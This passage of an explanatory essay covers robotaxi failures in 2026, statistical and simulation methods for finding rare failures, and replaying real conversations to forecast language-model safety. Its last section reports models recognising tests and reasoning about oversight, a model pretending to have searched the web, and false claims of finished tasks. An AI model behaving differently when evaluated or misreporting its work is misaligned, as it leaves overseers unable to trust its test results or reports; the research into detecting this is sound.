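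A month later, several cars got stuck in a flash flood in Atlanta. One journalist's trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours (AJC, 2026). Her car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it drove into the deeper water on the right and got stuck again, while human drivers were getting through in the left lane. Waymo said the storm had flooded the streets before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, one of several signals it uses. By 25 May the company had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

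The car in San Antonio detected the water and its software had a response to it, so these floods were not *unforeseen* conditions. But the response was wrong for a fast road. Waymo may never have tested floods on such roads, which would make the failure *foreseen but untested*. Or it may have tested them and counted slowing down as correct, which would make it a *misleading pass*. The filing includes no test history, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

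In Atlanta, the more likely cause was deep water without a warning, a condition that was foreseen but that nobody had tested. A flash flood can arrive before an alert does, and a burst water main triggers no weather alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst main, and Waymo didn't answer.

A familiar city can also produce new conditions. Waymo had carried passengers in San Francisco for years when heavy rain flooded some streets in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that cars stopped in or near the water and blocked junctions. The company paused service for a day, and again before the next storms, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Its tests and earlier driving may have represented the city's streets well, but not a season that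 forecasters expected to bring record El Niño weather.

### Copies that fail together

The exposure formula also assumes that uses are independent, which can be badly wrong for identical copies. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they fail independently, about one car gets stuck each day, and ten on the same day would be very unlikely. If they all depend on one system, such as a data network, that fails one day in 1,000 and stops every car, the average is still one stuck car per day, but all 1,000 get stuck on the same day and none on the other 999 days.

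For a single day, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one stuck car for each fleet. This is right for the independent cars, but the true chance for the linked ones is 0.1%. The linked fleet looks better in everyday use, and the company has about a 70% chance of seeing no failure in its first year.

People react to a strange event in different ways, but computer drivers all react the same way. Koopman calls this problem a "common cause failure" in an interview with Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Even if 98% of cars handle the event correctly, he points out, a fleet of a thousand will have a lot of cars in trouble, which works out to about 20 at the same time.

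The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows how wide deployment can turn a small weakness into a large failure. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. With signals out across the city, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

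A backlog of requests to remote workers grows quickly once requests exceed capacity. If workers can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait half an hour. Stuck cars can also block each other, as in images that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, describes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith suggests that sorting this out may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, because someone may have to free one car before another can move.

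GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times during a power cut. Workers had to move about 60 of the cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with it.

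*Misleading pass* best describes this failure. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. The important difference in the large outage was the number of cars asking for help at once. Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and he and Matt Wansley had already called for plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants. An ordinary scenario test would not have shown the problem because it involves only one car, which would have received its answer promptly.

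Koopman proposes a full, city-wide dress rehearsal for robotaxis in San Francisco before the next major earthquake. He argues that only a trial run will reveal assumptions that nobody knew they were making, such as that they have the right phone number for a hospital. The US aviation regulator requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, with volunteers playing casualties. Like any staged test, a robotaxi rehearsal would leave out disasters its planners had not imagined, but it would include the fleet, the remote staff and the fire service together.

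On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also suspected a communications breakdown. Tech Brew (2026) reported some collisions but no injuries. China then suspended new permits for robotaxis, including those of Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

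The cause is too uncertain for a firm classification. If the cars did lose their connection, the condition was foreseeable, since networks fail. Baidu might never have tested a loss of connection across the whole fleet. Or it might have tested one car and recorded a pass when it stopped as designed, without considering how a hundred stopped cars would affect an expressway. In either case, the cars could have stopped without anything unusual happening on Wuhan's streets that evening.

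A small number of language models support services in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can appear in many unrelated products at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. Buying from several companies reduces this risk less than one might expect, because models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, according to studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). A hospital that uses a second model to check the first therefore can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

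### Smoke, fire and the "edge case"

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, met heavy smoke from a fire that emergency crews were fighting. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out, and the crews then placed traffic cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox described the incident in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered all 105 vehicles that had run the software, and by 15 July Zoox had updated those in use.

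Zoox described the repair as an improvement to an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so smoke was not *unforeseen*. The company may have tested smoke only in easier forms, for example with cones already in place, and so left this combination *untested*. Or it may have tested scenes like this one and the car passed, in which case the pass was *misleading*. The filing gives no reason to favor either explanation. According to the filing, Zoox concluded after a review that this was the only event of its kind the company had experienced.

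In a letter dated 8 July to developers of driverless cars, the regulator NHTSA (2026) identified a pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", the kind of shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers. He asked developers to focus their resources on the problem at once and to present their solutions at meetings that month.

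Zoox's finding and Morrison's letter are compatible because how rare an event seems depends on how much driving the observer has data on. A fleet of about a hundred cars may encounter a burning building without cones only once, while an agency that collects reports from every company sees many similar events. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, most passengers will never be on such a trip, but a company with 500,000 trips a week will have about 50 of them in that time.

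The dispute is also partly about what "edge case" means. Yoshida describes edge cases as situations that challenge a system's operating limits, such as power cuts, floods and snowstorms, and calls these events inevitable. In this sense, even an everyday event can be an edge case if it exceeds those limits. Morrison was objecting to the other sense, in which an edge case is a rare event. A company that uses the term in the first sense can easily give the public the impression that the events are rare.

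Engineers have limited time and can reasonably defer work on rare conditions if they have measured how often those conditions occur and estimated the harm, which may be large when a car blocks an ambulance. If a system can't handle a common condition, bad luck is a poor explanation. The developer should ask why its catalogue of conditions or its pass criteria missed the problem, because the same weakness may have let others through.

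### More incidents at a lower rate

The number of incidents can rise even as a system gets safer, because the fleet is driving more miles. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and has ten incidents. A year later, better software has cut the rate to two per million miles, but the fleet drives ten million miles a week and has 20 incidents. If human drivers would have had eight incidents per million miles on the same roads, the fleet has 60 fewer incidents a week than they would have had over the same distance.

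Waymo has a low injury rate, and Engadget cites figures showing far fewer robotaxi crashes than human drivers have. It also reports experts' fears that robotaxi failures will become more pronounced as the technology spreads. The figures and the fears may both be right. Dallas Observer reports that crashes involving automated driving systems across the United States fell from 118 in January 2026 to 88 in February and 31 in March. Without the miles driven in each month, this doesn't show that the cars became safer.

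The reply works less well for failures that come in batches or that hurt nobody in the car. The L.A. Times found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries. That is good for passengers, but the crash rate also excludes incidents such as a parked robotaxi delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. A rate per mile also averages an evening with many failures over months with few. Dispatchers and tow crews have to handle those failures all at once, so they care about the largest number of cars that will need help in the same hour, which can grow with the fleet even while the injury rate falls.

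Regulators have acted on such failures without waiting for injuries. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included cars entering a construction zone, where Waymo said nobody was hurt.

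## Generating scenarios that nobody wrote down

Because people can't list every dangerous condition in advance, researchers have written programs that generate test scenarios for simulators. Some of these programs only look for situations in which a car crashes, while others also estimate how often such crashes would happen. Both kinds can greatly reduce the number of simulation runs needed, but the scenarios they can produce are limited by the model of the world that people have built or trained.

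### Why ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs

The simplest approach is to imitate everyday traffic. Engineers use recordings to model how people drive, then have the simulator choose each manoeuvre as often as real drivers make it. In nearly every run, the car drives safely and the engineers learn nothing about crashes. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu of Mcity and his colleague Shuo Feng explain that the rarer an event is, the more data engineers need to learn anything about it.

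They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, the explosive growth in combinations as a scenario gains parameters. Neural networks have handled huge numbers of combinations well. The board game Go has about 10^360 possible states, and programs play it better than any person. But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so a program can learn from each one, whereas most hours of driving contain almost no information about crashes.

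Suppose a car crashes in one simulated trip in a million, and engineers want to estimate this rate to within about 10%. They need about 100 crashes, because chance can easily shift a count of that size by ten. This takes

100 ÷ 0.000001 = 100 million runs.

A thousand computers would need nearly 12 days at ten seconds a run, and almost four months if the crash were ten times as rare.

### Importance sampling

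Engineers can make dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, a method that statisticians call importance sampling. They need a traffic model that gives the natural probability p(x) of any complete run *x*. They also choose an altered distribution q(x), in which danger is more common, and the simulator draws its runs from that. The probability of a failure *F* is then

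P(F) = E_q[1_F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)].

The term 1_F(x) is 1 if the car fails in run *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and E_q means the average over runs drawn from *q*. If testers make a certain run 1,000 times as common as it is in traffic, a failure in that run gets a weight of 1/1,000. The two changes cancel, so the average is still correct.

For example, take a cyclist riding beside the car. In the traffic model, the cyclist swerves sharply in one trip in 100,000. The car crashes in a tenth of those trips and in no others, which gives one crash per million trips. If testers make the cyclist swerve in half of all runs, each crash has the weight

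p(x) ÷ q(x) = 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002.

They can expect about 95 crashes in 1,900 runs, and the estimate is

95 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,900 = 0.000001.

Its error is again about 10%, but the testers have needed 1,900 runs instead of 100 million.

However, the formula gives no weight to anything that the traffic model leaves out. If the model contains no horses, p(x) is 0 for every run with a horse. Testers could add a horse to half of the runs and see the car hit it every time, but each crash would have the weight 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0, and the estimated crash rate would stay the same. They would have found a fault to repair, but they wouldn't know how much it adds to the risk on real roads. The estimate is also too low if the model includes an event but underestimates its probability. If real cyclists swerve ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by swerving will be ten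 times too low, however many runs the testers add.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Testers can also get the estimate wrong even when the traffic model is perfect, because they have to guess where the failures are before choosing *q*. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a wrong guess can produce an estimate that is far too low but looks reliable.

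Their proof uses a single quantity that follows a bell curve, which could be the moment another driver pulls out. Suppose the car crashes if the driver is at least five standard deviations late or at least four early. The testers know only about late drivers, so they centre their sampling on drivers who are five standard deviations late. They will estimate about 0.29 crashes per million trips, which is correct for late drivers alone. The true total is about 32 per million, 110 times as high. Drivers who are at least four standard deviations early will almost never appear in the sample, so the estimate will look stable from one batch of runs to the next.

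Arief and colleagues address this problem by estimating an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a neural network to mark out a region of inputs that contains every failure, along with some harmless cases, and then estimate the probability of the whole region. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the estimate overstates the risk. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making a dangerous input more extreme never makes it safe. This condition can fail in traffic. For example, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be in danger at one running speed but clear the lane in time at a higher one.

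A mistaken guess about the car can have the same effect. Testers often choose *q* using a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the real software. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that if the real software is unsafe in situations the surrogate handles well, the altered traffic will rarely include those situations, and the estimated crash rate may be too low. They combine several surrogates to cover more unsafe situations and adjust the mixture as test results arrive. This reduces the risk, but the tests can still miss a weakness that none of the surrogates has.

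### Removing the uneventful moments

Importance sampling also becomes harder as scenarios get longer and busier. Liu and Feng note that the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so it has mostly been used for short scenes with few vehicles. To test longer drives, engineers need a way to decide which surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous, and when.

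A neural network could learn to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. But the curse of rarity applies here too, since the network would spend nearly all its training on moments when its actions could not matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues remove those moments. For each tenth-of-a-second step, they estimate whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as the next second. They delete the steps where it isn't and join up the rest, so the network learns only from moments when another vehicle's behaviour could affect safety. They keep near-misses, because the network also has to learn which manoeuvres do not end in a crash.

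In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received a reward only when the car crashed. Editing the training data removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary network trained on all the steps made no progress.

To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate rather than for causing as many crashes as possible, because a network that maximised crashes could specialise in one easy type and leave the others unsampled. Most vehicles drove naturally, and only selected ones made a dangerous move at selected moments, with a known probability that the researchers could correct for. When the network learned from drives produced by its own latest version, crashes became more frequent during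 training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

They tested the method on a simulated two-lane motorway, with each test covering 400 metres. In natural traffic, the car crashed about 0.16 times per million tests, and it took 190 million tests to measure this rate to within 30%. In the altered traffic, the car crashed about 3,200 times per million tests, and an average of 91,000 tests gave the same precision after weighting. This cut the distance needed by a factor of 2,100, from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000. The weighted results also matched natural traffic in the types of crash. The same altered traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining, and testing was about 1,000 times as fast as in natural traffic.

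The team also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, one of them Mcity. Across all their experiments, they report that the method reduced the testing needed by factors of 1,000 to 100,000. In an article from the University of Michigan's engineering news service, Feng says he hopes the method will also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

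Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with those from the simulated natural traffic. How well they match real traffic depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones. Feng and colleagues treat the simulated drivers as representative because the model comes from large sets of recorded driving. Yet Liu and Feng had written that models of dangerous behaviour were still far from accurate enough, and that their errors cause gaps between simulation and reality. A faster way to compute the estimates can't correct errors in the simulated drivers.

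### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who want to fix a self-driving car need an example of a failure, preferably a likely one, and may not need the crash rate at first. Adaptive stress testing searches for such a failure by treating the car's surroundings as an opponent. This opponent is a program that chooses what happens at each step of the simulation, such as how a pedestrian moves or how large an error the sensors make.

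The simulator can be a black box, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. It only has to report how likely the chosen events were and whether the car failed. The search program tries to maximize its total reward. It loses points for each unlikely event, in proportion to the logarithm of the event's probability, so the sum reflects the probability of the whole sequence. If the run ends without a failure, it also loses points for the distance by which it missed one, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). The program can use this penalty to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure before it has caused one.

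Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. The pedestrian may lunge into the road, which has a probability of one in 1,000. Or the car's sensors may make three errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 20, which gives

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000.

The search should select the lunge because it is eight times as likely. Without the penalty for unlikely events, the program could make the pedestrian leap ten metres sideways and report a crash that would never happen.

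The method has been useful in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also searched for cases where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and the results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X. A later paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an older search technique and found failures that were more likely to occur.

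The program outputs a failure and the probability of one path to it, but that path can be a tiny part of the total risk. In Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 equally rare types of surprise, each type accounts for one in 100,000 surprises. Fixing one would be worthwhile but would hardly change the crash rate. Engineers also can't draw conclusions from the share of runs that end in a crash, because the program is trying to cause crashes. To estimate a crash rate, they have to sample from known probabilities and weight the results, as in importance sampling.

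The search also finds only what testers define as a failure. For a car, this could be a collision or a near-miss, according to *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021). A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine hits nothing, so a search for collisions would count it as a success. Testers could add a rule against blocking emergency vehicles, but only if they had thought of that failure.

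### Scenarios from crash records

Engineers can build test scenarios from real crashes. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started with 143 video-recorded crashes in China, each between two passenger cars. Zhou reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, chose the most common type of crash, rear-end collisions, and turned it into a logical scenario with four parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the braking of the car in front. The ranges and step sizes chosen for these parameters gave 60,480 concrete scenarios.

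A search algorithm then looked for the dangerous ones, with Baidu's Apollo software driving the rear car in a simulator. Of 11,000 tests, 23% ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% when Zhou picked scenarios at random. The algorithm also reached 97% "coverage" of crash scenarios, but this was a percentage of the crash scenarios that four search methods had found between them, so it excludes any that all four missed.

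More serious omissions happened before the search began. Nearly a third of the 143 crashes took place on wet, waterlogged or icy roads, more than a quarter happened at night, and in more than a fifth something blocked the view. The test scenario has a dry road, daylight and a clear view. Zhou also removed outlying values from the parameter ranges, so the average braking of the car in front never exceeds 1.85 m/s², about a fifth of what tyres on a dry road allow. Apollo therefore never had to respond to an emergency stop, an obvious cause of rear-end crashes. Much of the value of real crash records comes from the strange and extreme events they contain, and a method that keeps only typical features leaves those out.

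Crash records detailed enough to reconstruct are also scarce. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, built a program that steers simulated traffic towards a chosen type of crash. In 1,000 runs for each type, it produced two kinds of sideswipe in 14.7% and 11.0% of runs, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for a simpler method. Although the title refers to human crash data, the program learned from synthetic crashes. For the motorway crashes, the researchers combined cars that had passed the same place at different times so that they collided. For the junction crashes, they ran a traffic model until its road users hit one another. The experiment shows good control over the type of crash, but it doesn't show that real crashes develop this way.

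### Language models as scenario writers

Language models can supply ideas that aren't in any crash database and write the code a simulator needs. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a model written descriptions from a hazard analysis, such as a child running out between parked vehicles. Of 200 scenarios the model turned into code, 94.2% ran without syntax errors and 91.5% matched the description. This saves engineers a good deal of programming, but the hazards still came from the analysis.

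Their coverage figure needs the same caution as Zhou's. They varied five parameters with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 possible values, and reported 100% coverage because every value had appeared in at least one test. Nine well-chosen tests would be enough for that score. The number of combinations is

7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120,

and they had run a little over 1,000 scenarios. A separate figure, for combinations that they had identified as critical, was 87%.

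Researchers have also given language models a larger role, proposing a scenario, receiving the result and trying again. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes such a system, which ran on a laptop. One model designed a room full of obstacles for a simulated robot, which had to visit numbered tiles in the right order. A second model criticised the design, and the first revised it. The system then ran the simulation and either varied a layout that had caused trouble or tried something new.

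The researchers ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each. The robot failed more often than in random layouts, where it had completed about 80% of runs. One of the hardest designs put a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs of this design, the robot hit obstacles 89 times and failed to finish 22 times. Random placement would rarely produce this cluster, and the written description also helps engineers see what the difficult layouts have in common.

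The researchers had to tell the models what the room could contain. When they removed the description of the surroundings, the models produced obstacles larger than the rules allowed. When they removed the description of the robot, the models placed obstacles on its starting point. These descriptions prevent useless tests, but they also limit the models to scenarios that fit what the researchers described.

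*SPHINX* adds information about why a particular driving system fails. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) record which parts of the camera image influence the system's decisions, how uncertain its choices are, and how abruptly it changes them. A model that can interpret images uses this record to diagnose the failure, and a language model then writes scenarios that should expose the same weakness. For instance, if the car reacts late to an oncoming vehicle, the new scenarios vary how fast that vehicle approaches. The researchers then retrain the driving system on the results.

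Before retraining, four driving systems completed an average of 22% to 37% of the test scenarios without an infraction. Retraining on SPHINX's scenarios raised this to between 86% and 93%, compared with 58% to 70% for the better of two earlier language-model generators. The gain is large, but the test scenarios came from the same three generators as the training material, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems would handle unfamiliar kinds of trouble. The five types of scenario were also ordinary, and an engineer could have listed them all: a car cutting in, sudden braking, a parked vehicle pulling out, a collision at a junction and a driver going the wrong way. SPHINX's contribution was to find difficult versions of them for each system.

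SPHINX also discards any scenario that refers to a vehicle, map or object the simulator lacks. A language model can easily suggest a hopping kangaroo, but SPHINX discards that scenario if the simulator has no kangaroo.

### Diffusion models and crashes nobody could avoid

A program rewarded for causing crashes may drive another vehicle into the car being tested when there is no time to react. Engineers learn nothing about the car's software from such a crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many generated crashes a careful and competent driver would have avoided.

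The CARS system uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and converts them step by step into a plausible sequence of accelerations and turns. The model first learns from recorded traffic. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it so that one vehicle at a time comes into conflict with the tested car. If a different vehicle becomes the greater threat, the system can switch to that one. After each crash, the researchers replace the tested car's response with a reference driver's, using a braking model from a UN regulation, and check whether the crash still happens.

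| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with physically implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this measure, more than half of the crashes from each of the three other generators were no evidence against the tested car. The CARS figure depends on the choice of reference driver. Two other driver models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three models. Without retraining, the CARS figure fell to 76.4% on Chinese motorways and 57.5% at German roundabouts, where braking alone may not be enough to avoid a crash.

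The check also has the same weakness as an ordinary replay, because the attacking vehicle can't respond to the reference driver. The reference driver may therefore get credit for avoiding a collision that a responsive attacker might still have caused. CARS also tests only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists would need other movement models and other standards of responsibility.

### Worlds rendered from video

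Most of these generators arrange objects that a simulator already contains, but a learned world model can also produce the objects. A world model is a neural network, trained largely on video, that generates what a vehicle's sensors would record next as the vehicle moves. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar data as well as camera images.

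Engineers can control the model with a written request, a layout of roads and road users, or the car's driving commands. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, none of which its cars had recorded. The model can also continue a real recording after the car has left its original path, where methods that reconstruct the scene from recorded images fail. Engineers are therefore no longer limited to programs that vary existing pedestrians, and can request something new, such as a horse.

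Engineers then need to know whether the invented horse, elephant or flood behaves like a real one. Waymo emphasises the realism of its scenes but publishes no measurements of it. A scene that looks convincing to people is weak evidence, because the test result depends on how the car's software interprets the sensor data. For a flood, engineers would have to check at least three things separately.

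- **Sensor data:** They could flood part of a test track to a known depth, record it with the car's cameras and lidar, and compare the recording with a generated version. The lidar deserves special attention, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no laser measurements.
- **The car's motion:** Deep water slows a car and can stop or float it. If the generated view keeps moving forward as it would on a dry street, the simulation will show a safe crossing that no real car could make.
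- **Other people:** Some drivers turn round at a flood, some stop and some follow the car ahead. Recordings of real floods could show whether the simulated drivers do these things in similar proportions.

An elephant is harder to check, because the engineers may have no sensor recordings of one. Waymo can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data, and says this is the most realistic kind because the scene comes from a real event. Footage from a country where elephants cross the road would show how they walk. But the lidar data would still be a guess, and the elephant in the video was reacting to a different car. If the tested car drove closer, the model would have to generate a response that the footage doesn't show.

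World models are also better at finding failures than at estimating how often they occur. A model prompted for an elephant generates one every time, no matter how rarely one appears on real roads. To calculate how much elephants contribute to overall risk, engineers would need p(x), the real-world probability of the scenario, from another source such as wildlife records or years of driving data, and nobody has a reliable figure for the rarest events.

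Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before the San Antonio flood that led to its recall. The company therefore already had a tool that could depict floods, but outsiders can't tell whether its engineers had used it to test driving on flooded high-speed roads, or whether the simulated water was realistic enough for such a test.

### What recombination can reach

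Critics object that a scenario generator can only search cases that its simulator or training data can represent. Defenders reply that it can combine familiar elements into cases that no person would write down. Examining failures on real roads is one way to judge how far each side is right.

Waymo's review of its road-testing events supports the defenders, because many of the events missing from its catalogue involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces. A simulator already contains vehicles and driveways, so a search that could vary the vehicles' paths freely would probably have produced many of these cases. The near-collisions in the ACAS X tests are another example, since the simulator had all the necessary aircraft movements and the search put them in a dangerous order.

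The kangaroo is a harder case because an ordinary simulator would reveal the error in estimating distance only if the animal hopped rather than slid along the ground. A world model trained on enough video may well generate the hop, because it has far more material to combine. This considerably weakens the objection for objects and their movements. But a person or another program still has to request the kangaroo, and the generated lidar data has to show it at the right distance.

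Scenario generators do worst when a failure depends on something outside the simulated street. During the San Francisco power cut, too many of Waymo's cars sent requests for remote help at once. A generator could have rendered ten thousand dark junctions for one car without exposing this problem. To find it, engineers would have had to simulate the fleet and the remote staff together. Even a simple search that varied the number of dark signals would then probably have exposed it.

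For this reason, a wider simulation with ordinary scenes can be more useful than more imaginative scenes. How failure is defined matters as much. Most of the generators described here search for collisions, but many of the robotaxi failures that worried regulators in 2026 involved blocked roads and delayed emergency crews.

Developers could measure the range of scenarios a generator can produce by fixing its settings on a certain date and collecting the unexpected situations that the fleet meets afterwards. For each situation, they would check whether the generator had already produced an equivalent, could have produced one with more runs, or could not represent it. More computing would help where more runs were enough, but situations the generator could not represent would require a change to the simulator or its training data.

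## Testing a language model on replayed real use

A chatbot developer can take test cases from the huge number of requests users typed into the previous version, whereas a scenario generator needs people to build its world first. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI now samples conversations with the previous version, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts how often the reply is unacceptable. This method, which resembles log replay in driving, can reveal failures nobody thought of and gives the company a forecast to compare with what happens after release.

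### Why written prompts resemble a test track

People who write test prompts by hand target the failures they have in mind. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Few testers would have thought to write a prompt to catch such odd behavior.

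Written tests also distort estimates of how often models fail, because developers deliberately collect difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content for 6.7% of the prompts in one of OpenAI's hard test sets, but in only 0.11% of its replies to ordinary users. Hard prompts are useful for comparing how models handle difficult cases, but not for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use.

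Language models can often recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise on a test track. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

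A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how the model was being overseen in 62% and 76% of runs in two groups of tests for misbehaviour such as scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's published document about the model's testing. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model.

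### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers sample users' messages at random from recent conversations. If they draw the second tax question, they keep everything up to that point, including GPT-5.2's first answer, and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 answers the second question, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
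3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, in each category. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

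Williams and colleagues applied this method to four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task.

The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions before release, then improved the replay software and registered new predictions before anyone had looked at the real rates. The revised predictions were therefore blind to the outcome, though not made entirely before release.

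### Where the forecasts beat the hard prompts

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's hard prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 12 cases (92%), replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall, while the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

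That gap is encouraging but rests on few cases, only four of which came from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the scores could not rise or fall. These misses still count against the hard prompts, since users did encounter such content, but a larger set of extremism prompts might have narrowed the gap.

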